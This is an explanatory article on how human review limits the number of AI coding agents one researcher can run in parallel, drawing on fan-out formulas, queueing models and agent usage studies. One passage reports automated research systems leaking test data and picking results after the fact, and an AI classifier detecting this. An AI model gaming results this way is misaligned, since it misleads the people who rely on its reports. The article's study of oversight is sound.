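# Human review as the limit on how many AI agents one researcher can direct

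## What does it mean to say that human review limits parallel agents?

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools, such as editing files and running programs, without a person directing each step. The best known are coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which researchers whose work relies on code also use. One person can run several agents at once on separate tasks, a practice called parallel agents. A common view is that the number worth starting depends more on the person than on the agents, because someone has to check the agents' work and checking is slow. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that AI writes code faster than humans can review it, and cites a company where an order to double output with AI increased the review load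 to match.

### Four agents and one researcher

A researcher who trains small language models might start four agents on a Monday morning. The first will fix a data loader, the code that feeds training examples to the model, because it has been skipping some files. The second will run an ablation, which means retraining her new method without one component to see how much that component contributes. The third will reproduce a baseline, an earlier method whose published score hers has to beat. The fourth will write an analysis script that turns finished runs into a figure.

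The researcher first briefs each agent, writing down what she wants, what the agent must leave alone and what will count as done. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects and found that such a written plan often also serves as the agent's instructions. After the briefing, she can watch the agent or leave it to work. Leaving it makes parallel agents possible, because she can brief a second agent while the first one works. One of Park's participants, a graduate student making figures for publication, described doing this.

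The data loader comes back first, as a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes that waits for someone to accept it into a shared codebase. She reads the changed lines and runs the test suite, a collection of small programs that each check one thing the code should do. Then she loads some data herself and counts the files, because nobody had written a test for skipped files. If she is satisfied, she merges the pull request, which adds the changes to the codebase, and everyone who works from it then depends on them. If she isn't, she sends the agent new instructions or corrects the code by hand, then reviews it again. The developers in Park's study rarely finished a review in one pass.

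All of this is review, which covers everything a person does to decide whether to accept a result. An older theory of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots folded this step into monitoring. Park's developers treated it as a stage of its own, and it seems to be the one that occupies people most. When the authors sorted 1,114 remarks from online discussions by stage, 366 concerned review and only 73 concerned watching the agent work. (That counts what people write about, which may differ from where their hours go.)

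Reading the code is not enough to check the other three results. For the ablation, she has to check the settings to be sure that both versions trained for the same number of steps and differ only in the missing component. She also has to look through the logs in case the run crashed and restarted. For the baseline, she has to check that no test examples leaked into the training data, which would invalidate the score. For the figure, she needs to know which runs the script included and which it dropped. If an agent has written "removing the component lowers the score by two points", she has to decide whether the runs support that claim.

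A polished write-up hides most of this. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether an AI classifier could detect data leakage in the work of automated research systems. The classifier was correct 45.5% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, slightly worse than a coin toss, and 80% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. For detecting results that a system had picked after the fact from several attempts, the same additions raised accuracy from 53.5% to 70%. The classifier was a language model, so the percentages don't transfer to people, but a human reviewer who reads only the paper is missing the same evidence.

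### The exact claim

Talk about parallel agents tends to run together four different quantities:

- the number of agents running
- the number of results they produce
- the number of results the person accepts
- the number of accepted results that are correct

Published figures often measure only how many agents are running or how many results they produce. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, which measures agents running. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for supervising several coding agents, and the 16 developers who tried it got through tickets (small assigned tasks) 63% faster. That is a gain in results produced, because the experiment did not require anyone to review or merge code. The amount of correct, accepted work may well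 have increased too, but the experiment could not show this.

The claim is that when one person directs several agents on a given kind of task, with the standard of review held fixed, the person's *review throughput* is the *binding limit* on the output of correct, accepted work. Review throughput is the number of results the person can review to that standard in a given time. It is the binding limit if raising it alone would increase that output. Past some number of agents, adding another only increases the number of results waiting for review.

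Suppose each agent takes an hour to produce a result and the researcher takes twenty minutes to review one. Ignore briefing time, and assume for now that every result passes. She can review three results an hour, so with N agents the number she accepts per hour is the smaller of N and 3. Review is therefore the binding limit when she has more than three agents. With four, the backlog of unreviewed results grows by one an hour and reaches eight after eight hours.

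| Change to the four-agent setup | Produced per hour | Accepted per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 |
| Two more agents | 6 | 3 |
| Agents work twice as fast | 8 | 3 |
| Review takes 15 minutes | 4 | 4 |
| Review takes 10 minutes | 4 | 4 |

Adding agents or making them faster doesn't increase the number of results she gets through, while quicker review does so at once. In the last row, she could review six results an hour but the agents produce only four, so the agents are now the limit. Whether review is the limit therefore depends on the person, her tasks and her tools, and can change from one month to the next. Hardware can also be the limit from the start. Two of the researcher's four tasks involve training models, and if she has the hardware for only one training run at a time, she will be waiting for the machines. The number of agents one person can keep usefully busy, which robotics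 researchers call fan-out, can be estimated with similar arithmetic under more realistic assumptions.

The claim that human review limits parallel agents holds only if the standard of review is fixed. Suppose that 20 of every 100 results are wrong. A careful reviewer, who spends twenty minutes on each result, catches 16 of the 20 and accepts 84 results, of which 4 are wrong. A hurried reviewer, who spends ten minutes on each, catches 8 and accepts 92, of which 12 are wrong. Someone who reviews nothing accepts all 100. If none of them rejects good work, all three end up with the same 80 correct results, and the one who reviews nothing finishes first. Counting only correct, accepted results therefore favors not checking at all, unless the standard also limits accepted errors. It might require that no more than one accepted result in twenty is wrong. Only the careful reviewer meets that standard,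 so the limit on parallel agents depends on her speed.

These figures are invented, but the trade-off between speed and care is real, and software engineers measured it long before AI agents existed. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects several studies of code inspection, the formal, line-by-line review of a program. In one study, inspectors found errors in 1.6% of lines when they worked at 50 lines an hour, and in 0.6% at 200 lines an hour. On a 200-line file, that is about three errors in four hours, compared with about one in one hour. The faster inspector finds more errors per hour but leaves about two more in the file.

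Any errors the researcher missed in review would spread to other experiments. Her ablation and her baseline both train on data from the same loader, so if she approves a bad fix to the loader and reruns them, the fault affects both results.

### How much faster agents write than people read

The claim seems plausible at first because agents write faster than people read. Long and colleagues compare agent output of 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second with roughly 5.3 for an adult reader. A token is the unit of text that language models read and write, about three-quarters of an English word.

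The agent speeds come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which logged 4,265 sessions by 43 developers, mostly during the developers' own research. The lower speed is the median for Codex and the higher one is the median for Claude Code. The reading speed comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which pooled 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At 0.75 words per token, that is 5.3 tokens a second. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, or about 4 to 7 tokens a second. One agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as a typical person reads while it is generating text.

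This is only a rough guide to review time, and it errs in both directions. The agent speeds apply only while the model is generating text, and agents spent about 60% of their time on a request running tools, such as executing a test or searching files. Zhu's logs contain 187 million tokens of output from 2,783 hours of agents responding, an average of about 19 tokens a second, which is three and a half times reading speed. People also don't need to read, or can't read, much of that output. Hidden reasoning made up about 41% of Codex's output tokens, and commands to tools made up some of the rest.

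Brysbaert's reading speed overstates how fast a reviewer can work, because it measures people reading prose. The inspection guidance in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* works out to 100 to 200 lines of code an hour, including preparation. If a line runs to ten tokens, which is a guess, the upper end is 2,000 tokens an hour, compared with 19,000 for prose. Reading speed also doesn't include the time it takes to rerun an experiment.

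People don't read all of the output, either. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, each prompt led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. The figure was 3,200 words for users the study rated as experts and about 600 for novices, so the people best able to check the output also have the most to check. Reading 2,400 words takes about ten minutes at 238 words a minute, but in Zhu's logs the median pause before a person's next message was 1.4 minutes, long enough to read some 330 words. The comparison is loose because it sets an average from one group of users against a median from another, but people usually seem to skim or go straight to the part they need.

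In Zhu's logs, gaps before the person's next message took up 92% of total session time. This doesn't measure how long agents waited for review, because some people left sessions open for days. Capping each gap at one hour lowers the share to 64%, but that still includes lunch breaks, which can't be distinguished in the logs from time spent checking the agents' work.

The speed gap means that a researcher can't read everything several agents write. How many agents the researcher can handle depends instead on how long it takes to decide what to do with each result, which may be two minutes for a plot and a whole afternoon for a reproduced baseline.

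### Willison's worry, and why he went ahead

In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, the software engineer Simon Willison (2025) recalls being skeptical when he heard from engineers who ran several coding agents at once. AI-generated code needs review, he reasoned, so "the natural bottleneck on all of this is how fast I can review", a point others have repeated. He already found it hard to keep up with one model and expected a second to leave him further behind.

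When he published this in October 2025, he had nevertheless been running parallel agents for several weeks. His reasons had to do with the tasks he gave them. Some were research in a modest sense, such as building a proof of concept to find out whether two software libraries work together, with no plan to keep the code. Others were questions about how his existing code worked, which an agent could answer in a minute or two. He also gave agents small, low-stakes maintenance jobs, such as clearing a warning about an outdated function, and real work that he had specified in detail beforehand. He argued that code you weren't expecting is slow to review because you first have to work out what it is for and whether the approach is right. If you made those decisions yourself, you only have to confirm that the agent carried them out.

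None of this contradicts the worry. Three of his four kinds of task need little review, because he keeps nothing or because a mistake would do little harm. In the fourth, he does part of the work earlier, when he briefs the agent, which still takes his time, though perhaps less of it. He reported that he could still focus on reviewing and landing only one significant change at a time.

His categories carry over to research unevenly. A quick trial of an idea resembles his throwaway prototypes, and a researcher could run several at once with little to check. A reproduced baseline that will appear in a paper belongs with the significant changes, even if she specified it clearly, because she would still need to check whether test data leaked into training.

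Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, told Gergely Orosz in *New trend* that he still sometimes started agents in parallel, but less than he used to. "It's only so much my mind can review," he said.

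## How many agents can one reviewer keep busy, in theory?

Robotics researchers faced this question in the early 2000s, when robots could work alone for short stretches and one operator could look after several. Their estimate uses two quantities. *Unattended time*, which they called neglect time, is how long an agent works usefully before it needs the person again. *Interaction time* is the time a person spends on one task, including briefing the agent, answering questions and reviewing the work.

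### The fan-out formula

Suppose each of the researcher's agents works unattended for 60 minutes, and each task takes 20 minutes of her time, 5 for briefing and 15 for review. These numbers and all others in the worked example that follows are invented.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. With unattended time U and interaction time I, that share is I / (U + I), or 20/80. Each agent takes a quarter of the researcher's time, so she can keep four busy. Fan-out is one divided by the share:

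fan-out = (U + I) / I = U/I + 1

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains the same formula by counting how many interactions fit into one robot's unattended time. If the researcher finishes with the first agent at 9:00, she can review a second agent's work until 9:20, a third's until 9:40 and a fourth's until 10:00, when the first is ready for her again. Neither she nor the agents wait, and she reviews three results an hour. With a fifth agent she would still review three an hour, and each agent would spend 20 minutes of every cycle waiting for her.

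The "plus one" in the formula is the agent she is dealing with, which may be idle. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, allow for this by asking how much of the interaction time overlaps with useful activity. A car is moving for nearly all the time that someone steers it, while a factory robot stands still during setup. A coding agent is more like the robot while she reviews its work, so on average only three of the researcher's four agents are running.

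Olsen and Wood tested their version of the formula by having people race to search simulated mazes with three types of robot. The smarter robots could get around more obstacles without help. In the first race, the average number of robots people kept active, or fan-out, was 1.46 for the simplest type and 5.11 for the smartest. Activity time, which is how long a robot made progress after a command, rose almost in proportion. Because all three types had identical controls, dividing activity time by fan-out should give the same interaction time for each. The results were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, with no statistically significant difference. They couldn't measure interaction time directly, because most of it is thinking. The race is therefore better evidence for the proportion between activity time and fan-out than for any particular number of robots.

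### Faster agents and longer tasks

If the agents become twice as fast at the same tasks, unattended time drops to 30 minutes and fan-out to 2.5. Two agents together then deliver 2.4 results an hour. Adding a third, which spends part of its time waiting, raises output to three an hour, so the researcher needs fewer agents than before but gets the same amount done.

So a high fan-out doesn't necessarily mean high output. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lets its operator ignore it for longer. When Olsen and Wood cut one type of robot to a fifth of its original speed, the average number of active robots rose from 1.62 to 4.44.

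Unattended time can also grow because the tasks are bigger, and then each result contains more work. The useful measure in that case is U/I, the hours of agent work the researcher gets through per hour of her own, which is three in the original example. The table shows what happens when tasks grow from one hour of agent work to two.

| Interaction time for a two-hour task | Fan-out | Results per hour | Hours of agent work reviewed per hour |
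|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes (unchanged) | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 40 minutes (doubled) | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 60 minutes (tripled) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Longer tasks help only if interaction time, most of which is review, grows more slowly than the work. In research, this depends on how the extra time is used. If a model trains for twice as long, she has the same settings to check and a longer log, so the first row is about right. If the agent writes twice as much analysis code, she has twice as much to read and also has to check how the parts fit together, so the third or fourth row could apply.

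Briefing time can grow too. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic and can then work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions might take so long that the operator ends up worse off. A researcher who spends a morning writing a specification so that an agent can run all afternoon may be in the same position.

At the other extreme, an ablation that trains for 20 hours and takes the researcher an hour to brief and check has a fan-out of 21. Few researchers have the hardware for 21 training runs at once, so review is usually not the limit for work like this.

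### When agents don't wait

So far each agent has stood idle until the researcher got to it. She could instead give the agents a list of tasks and let each agent start a new one as soon as it finishes the last. Finished results would then wait for her review while the agents kept working.

The simplest model of such a queue is known as M/M/1. It assumes that results arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate. One person handles them in order of arrival. The time each takes varies randomly around a fixed average (both the gaps between arrivals and the handling times follow an exponential distribution), and the queue can grow to any length. If the average is 20 minutes, briefing included, her capacity is still three an hour. The mean time from a result's arrival until she has dealt with it is

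20 minutes / (1 − load)

where load is the arrival rate as a share of capacity. At 80% load, or 2.4 results an hour, the mean is 100 minutes, and there are four results on her desk on average. At 95% it is 400 minutes, with 19 on her desk. Going from 80% to 95% gets her less than half a result more per hour, and each result takes four times as long to clear. At 100% the queue has no stable length and keeps growing.

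The figures depend on the assumptions. If every result took exactly 20 minutes, the means would be 60 and 210 minutes. If she starts all her agents at nine in the morning, they will tend to finish together, which makes the waits longer. The model also assumes that she works at the same speed however busy she is. *Modeling Workload Impact* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) found that busier operators of unmanned vehicles left them waiting longer because of lapses in attention. Adding this effect to the paper's simulation made it reproduce the experimental data more accurately. The simple formula is therefore probably too optimistic at high load.

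Delay matters in research because the choice of the next experiment often depends on the result of the last one. A mean delay of 400 minutes is most of a working day, and by then several agents may have built on a result that nobody has reviewed.

Rejected work makes this worse. If one result in five fails review, the researcher still reviews three an hour but accepts only 2.4, so each accepted result takes 25 minutes of her time. Fan-out is still four because the agents are just as busy. Suppose the agents take on 2.4 new tasks an hour, which would be a comfortable 80% load if every result passed. If every failed result comes back for another full review with the same chance of failing, she has 2.4 / 0.8 = 3 reviews to do each hour, which puts her at 100% load, and the queue never reaches a stable length.

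### The share of the work that stays human

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the most that a job can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a share h of the original time stays as it was and the rest becomes s times as fast, then

speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

The speedup can't exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) applies the law to coding agents, treating human judgment as the part that nobody can run in parallel. He suggests choosing the number of agents based on how fast you can review their work, and guesses that for most people this is a low single-digit number.

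Suppose a task would take the researcher two hours by hand. With an agent, she still spends 20 minutes on it, so h is one sixth. A single agent does the other 100 minutes of work in 60, so the task takes 80 minutes and she is 1.5 times as fast. The ceiling is six times as fast, which she reaches with four agents in rotation, finishing three tasks an hour. More agents would add nothing, but cutting her 20 minutes to 10 would raise the ceiling to twelve times as fast.

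The law fits delegation imperfectly because it treats the human part as a piece of the original job, and much of review is work that delegation adds. If she had written the data loader herself, she wouldn't have had to work out what somebody else's code was doing. Her time per task can even exceed the time the job would have taken by hand. If she could correct a setting in three minutes but needs five to explain it to an agent, h is greater than one and the agent slows her down.

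### What shallower review does

The easiest way to cut interaction time is to read less carefully. Suppose 20% of results contain a flaw, and the chance of catching it in t minutes of reading is 1 − exp(−t/10). Ten minutes of reading then catches 63% of flaws, and another ten catches 63% of those that remain. This curve is an assumption, chosen for simplicity. Studies of code inspection found that faster readers caught fewer errors per line, which supports the idea that slower reading catches more flaws but not the exact shape of the curve.

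A 15-minute review catches 78% of flaws, and a 5-minute review catches 39%. Briefing takes 5 minutes in both cases, so the shorter review cuts interaction time from 20 minutes to 10. In the table, the researcher discards any result in which she finds a flaw and never rejects a good one.

| Minutes of review | Fan-out | Results reviewed per hour | Correct results accepted per hour | Flaws missed per hour |
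|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 12 | 9.6 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 4.8 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 4 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 3 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.03 |

Cutting review from 15 minutes to 5 doubles the number of results she handles per hour, but each flawed result is 2.7 times as likely to get past her. She therefore misses about 5.4 times as many flaws per hour, or one every 82 minutes instead of one every seven and a half hours.

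Fan-out also rises from four to seven, though neither the agents nor the tasks have changed. To meet the earlier standard, that no more than one in twenty accepted results is wrong, she has to read for about 16 minutes, and that reading time determines how many agents she can keep busy.

Whether shallow review is a mistake depends on how much harm a missed flaw does. She could measure that harm as the number of correct results whose value it cancels. Among the options in the table, reading nothing is best if that number is below about three, five minutes is best between three and four, 15 minutes between four and eight, and 25 minutes above eight. A wrong label on a plot for her own use probably cancels less than one correct result. A bad data loader affects every model trained on its output, so it could easily cancel more than eight. If she gave everything the same reading time, she would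 spend too long on the plot or too little on the data loader.

### Recent models of scarce attention

Economists have started to treat the cost of checking as a limit on the whole economy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a model in which the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on human time and experience. In the model, the *measurability gap* is the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check. This gap determines the *verifiable share*, the part of agents' work that people can afford to verify.

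Tasks fall into four kinds, depending on whether they are cheap to automate and whether they are affordable to check. Those that are both are safe to hand over. The paper's main concern is tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, because a firm that uses the unchecked output keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. Similarly, a researcher who skips a review gets her figure sooner, but whoever builds on her paper bears part of the harm from any error.

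Catalini and colleagues also argue that the supply of reviewers may shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing routine tasks that agents are now taking over. A student who has never debugged a data loader will probably be slow to review one, so the researcher's 15-minute review could take the next person in her group 30 minutes.

The paper's central result, that the gap widens, assumes that the cost of checking work falls more slowly than the cost of doing it. This is the condition from the table on longer tasks, applied to an economy. It may well hold for a reproduced baseline, where someone has to trace the data by hand. It seems less likely to hold for a task whose output a machine can check exactly, and the paper itself urges investment in tools that would make checking cheaper.

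Agents take up a person's time with questions as well as with work to review. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who can answer their questions. Each agent lacks a piece of information. In each period, it can either search the records for that information or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also leave a question for the person. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each search, interruption, answer and delay carries a penalty, and the aim is to keep the total low.

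An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner than an agent with none, so agents that interrupt less are not always better designed. An agent with nothing else to do may as well search for the answer first, since that might save the person an interruption. For an agent with other work, searching takes time from that work, but it can keep working while it waits for the person to reply. In one numerical example, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when one unit of other work is added.

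In this model, no score calculated for each question separately can always put the questions in the right order. In the paper's example, task A is urgent and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer alone. Task B is less urgent and its agent has a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If there is also a third task whose agent can't find the answer at all, the person should start with B, because A's agent will probably find its answer alone, and answering A first would make both other tasks wait.

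Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, which they call the pairwise price of shared attention. Suppose two agents have no other work and can get their answers only from the person, who is available half the time. The agent served second waits an extra two periods on average, and the price is the cost of that delay for the less urgent task. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, a policy based on these prices came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. It cut costs by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for deciding when to ask.

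These savings apply to questions during a task and only partly carry over to review. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct and take one period each, so it leaves out the time a person could save by answering carelessly. It also assumes that tasks affect one another only by competing for the person's time. The researcher's ablation and baseline both use the data loader, which is a reason to review the loader first, but the model doesn't include such dependencies.

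### Where the formula breaks down

The basic fan-out formula assumes that the agents' tasks are equal and independent, that switching between agents takes no time or effort, and that unattended time depends only on the agent and the task. None of these assumptions quite holds for coding agents.

Unequal tasks are the easiest to handle, because the researcher can add up the share of her time that each one takes. Suppose a plot needs 10 minutes of agent time and 2 of hers, the loader 60 and 20, the ablation 120 and 30, and the baseline 240 and 60. Dividing her time by the total for each task gives shares of 17%, 25%, 20% and 20%. These add up to 82%, so she can handle all four. Crandall and colleagues apply a stricter test to mixed teams of robots, requiring each robot's unattended time to be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. The plot fails this test, because its agent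 finishes in 10 minutes and the other three tasks could occupy her for 110. The simple sum is usually the better guide for coding agents, because a finished plot can wait without harm, while a neglected robot may crash. The stricter test suits an agent that has gone wrong and is still running.

Switching is harder to deal with. Olsen and Goodrich thought that the effort of picking up each robot's context again would probably be the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. If returning to a task takes the researcher five minutes, her interaction time is 25 minutes, fan-out falls to 3.4 and output falls to 2.4 results an hour. If that time grows with the number of agents, adding too many agents reduces output. For example, if each other agent she is running adds two minutes to every interaction, she gets 2.1 results an hour with three agents, 2.3 with four, 2.1 with five and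 under 1.8 with eight.

The evidence that switching takes more effort as the number of robots grows is mixed. In one of Olsen and Wood's races, the estimated effort per interaction rose with the number of active robots for one type of robot. In the first two races it did not differ significantly between types, although people kept far more of the smart robots active. In the third it was highest for the simplest robots, and people kept barely more than one of those active. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, found slightly shorter interactions in larger teams, though people with more robots were worse at choosing which one to help next. A researcher returning to an ablation has to recall its hypothesis, configurations and history of failed runs, while a robot in a maze has little context to remember, so I-time estimates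 from mazes probably understate the effort a researcher spends on switching. Osmani suggests letting a few results pile up and reviewing them in one sitting, which reduces switching but makes the first results wait longer.

An agent may also need help without anyone noticing. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) had people supervise four simulated drones and measured why drones were left waiting. Operators losing track of what was going on caused more waiting than either queues or the time spent on the interactions themselves. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that this would put a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person could supervise. A display that predicted when the operator would be overloaded made performance worse, because people tried to rearrange the whole schedule and were overwhelmed.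 Coding agents can send a message when they finish, which removes some of this waiting, but they send no message when they have misunderstood the task and are working on the wrong thing.

Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time W to the formula, which becomes U / (I + W) + 1. If each of the researcher's tasks waits 10 minutes for her, the estimate drops from four agents to three. Crandall and Cummings compared this version with the original and two other methods, using twelve people who each directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. Performance was best with four to six robots, which none of the four methods predicted consistently. The version with waiting time gave similar estimates whichever team size was measured, but they were too low. This may be partly because it counts the time an agent spends waiting as time the operator spends working.

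The original formula failed differently, in that its estimates rose almost in line with the size of the team measured. People with only two robots kept stepping in to correct them, which cut unattended time short, while people with eight left them alone. People with larger teams also sent robots on longer trips. Only the measurements from teams of six and eight gave estimates in the right range.

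Estimates for real systems vary just as widely. A review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, reports that one operator could control five combat drones, eight search munitions or twelve cruise missiles. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, so they needed a person only for decisions about the mission.

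A researcher who times herself with two agents is therefore likely to underestimate how many she could run, because she will interrupt them more than she needs to. Timing herself with eight could lead her to overestimate. The robots in the maze experiment either reached their goals or didn't, but an agent left alone for longer may produce more for her to check.

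## How many agents do people run at once?

Most people who use coding agents run one at a time. People used to running several usually settle on two to four, and a few report ten or more. The published counts are hard to compare because some are weekly peaks and others are averages, and people reporting their own use may count every session they have open.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex usage logs by OpenAI and university economists, provides the largest set of counts. It reports the most agents each user had working at once during one week in June 2026, counting agents as simultaneous if they worked in separate threads and overlapped for at least 30 seconds. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one agent at a time (67.4% on organizational accounts and 63.9% on individual ones), and most of the others peaked at two.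 Among OpenAI staff, only 10.7% never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6% reached five or more.

That difference probably has more to do with habit and cost than with review. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and many colleagues to learn from, but they presumably read no faster than other users.

A weekly peak is also a poor guide to how many agents someone runs in a normal hour. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee's agents worked a combined 2.5 hours, less than a third of an eight-hour day for one agent. At the 99th percentile, they worked about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock.

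Researchers at OpenAI use agents more heavily. The company reported 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, or about 25 hours, which is enough for three agents running throughout the working day or one running day and night. But use is very uneven. In mid-August, according to OpenAI, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) takes this gap as a sign that a few people are comfortable with many agents while most use them sparingly. Spending is only a rough measure of how many agents someone runs, since one long task can cost as much as several short ones. OpenAI also reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once. That count uses daily peaks and includes subagents (agents started by other agents),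 so some of these researchers may have started only one agent themselves.

*How engineers use AI agents today*, a survey by the software company Temporal, reports a median of five agents and a mean of 10.7, but respondents were asked how many agents their whole team was running.

### METR's seven staff members

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published averages of how many agents individuals run at once, based on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026. For each person and day, it averaged the number of active agents over the time when at least one was active. For example, someone who runs one agent for three hours and then two together for an hour has an average of 1.25 and a peak of two.

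| Staff member | Main agents | Main agents plus subagents | Estimated time savings | Hours of use per active day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 2.74 | 11.6× | 11.3 |
| B | 1.52 | 1.57 | 6.3× | 4.1 |
| C | 1.40 | 1.48 | 5.1× | 3.9 |
| D | 1.17 | 1.25 | 3.9× | 2.0 |
| E | 1.19 | 1.29 | 3.3× | 3.0 |
| F | 1.26 | 1.38 | 3.2× | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.07 | 2.1× | 1.3 |

Five of the seven, C to G, therefore had a single agent working for most of the time they used the tool. Even A, who often had more than ten terminal sessions open, averaged only 2.32 agents at once. He wrote detailed plans with instructions for verifying the work, which sometimes let an agent run for one to three hours while he started others. He also used a technique that feeds an agent the same prompt repeatedly, which METR notes may inflate his count when the agent keeps running without doing useful work.

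People who ran more agents also had larger estimated time savings. METR used a language model to estimate, from a condensed version of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. METR then divided that by the time the staff member had spent, measured as the number of ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if they were active in several sessions.

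METR doesn't claim that running more agents caused the savings, and there are good reasons not to. The sample was only seven people, so A's results strongly affect the overall pattern, and he also used Claude Code for almost three times as many hours a day as anyone else and planned his tasks with unusual care. The kind of task could explain both the savings and the number of agents, because a task that an agent can work on alone for two hours saves a lot of time and leaves the person free to start another agent. The extra tasks may also be worth less. One staff member looked back at eight pull requests and said they wouldn't have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time. The time estimates are also rough. METR checked the model's estimates against 34 human ones and found that the model's were typically within a factor of two or three, and more often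 too long than too short.

More importantly for the question of review, this method barely measures it. If A reads an agent's work for half an hour without typing, that time isn't counted, and neither is time spent reading a pull request outside Claude Code. METR also instructed the model to treat a request as successful when the user moved on to something else without complaint, but a user who hadn't checked the result would do the same. In A's most extreme transcript, he sent two messages and the agent compared 23 software tools against a specification. The model estimated that this would take a human 785 minutes, and the resulting factor of 196 implies about four minutes of A's time. The factor would be the same whether he studied the comparison carefully afterwards or never opened it.

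### Timing people who do two things at once

METR's randomized trial had trouble with parallel work for a different reason. Its first trial, in early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. A second trial began that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed their tasks in advance, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one, and the developers recorded how long each took.

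By February, METR (2026) had concluded that the new data were unreliable. One reason was that METR needed a time for each task, but some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran and found it hard to report how long each had taken. Suppose a developer briefs an agent for 5 minutes, it works for 40, and she reviews the result for 15. She briefs a second agent on a similar task as soon as the first one starts, and reviews its work after finishing the first review. Both tasks are done 75 minutes after she starts, but if she records each task from start to finish, they took 60 and 70 minutes, or 130 in total. If she records only her own minutes, they took 20 each, or 40 in total.

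METR considered it a more serious problem that developers avoided working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and other developers declined to take part. In the raw data, the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. It is considering assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. It would then no longer need to divide developers' time between tasks, but people who refuse to work without AI would still be missing from the study.

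### What experienced users say

In June 2026, Long and colleagues, who built the ParallelPilot dashboard, first interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly ran more than two sessions in parallel. Seven were PhD research interns and two were senior researchers, so their habits are better evidence about research than most evidence from software companies.

Eight of the 14 people reported running three sessions at once, the most common number, and most worked with two to four. The most each person had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, though one also described giving small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. On average, they estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time on parallel sessions and 49% on a single session. They usually started a second agent because they were waiting for the first.

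Their main limits were memory and attention. One person couldn't remember what they had told the agent in the first window by the time they got back to it. Others didn't notice when an agent had stopped to ask a question. A participant who ran five or six agents at once was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it.

Some projects also didn't have enough separate work. Eleven of the 14 split their code and tasks so that agents wouldn't interfere with each other. One had found that when agents overlapped in the same codebase, sorting out the conflicts took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have. Another used one tool for proofs and a second for experiments, which many researchers could also do.

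Few of these complaints are about reading code, but the interviewers asked how people coordinated and monitored their sessions, so they were most likely to hear about difficulties with those tasks. Some participants may also have avoided reading code. One caught up on sessions through the agents' written notes and said, "I'm not looking at code."

### An experiment with no review in it

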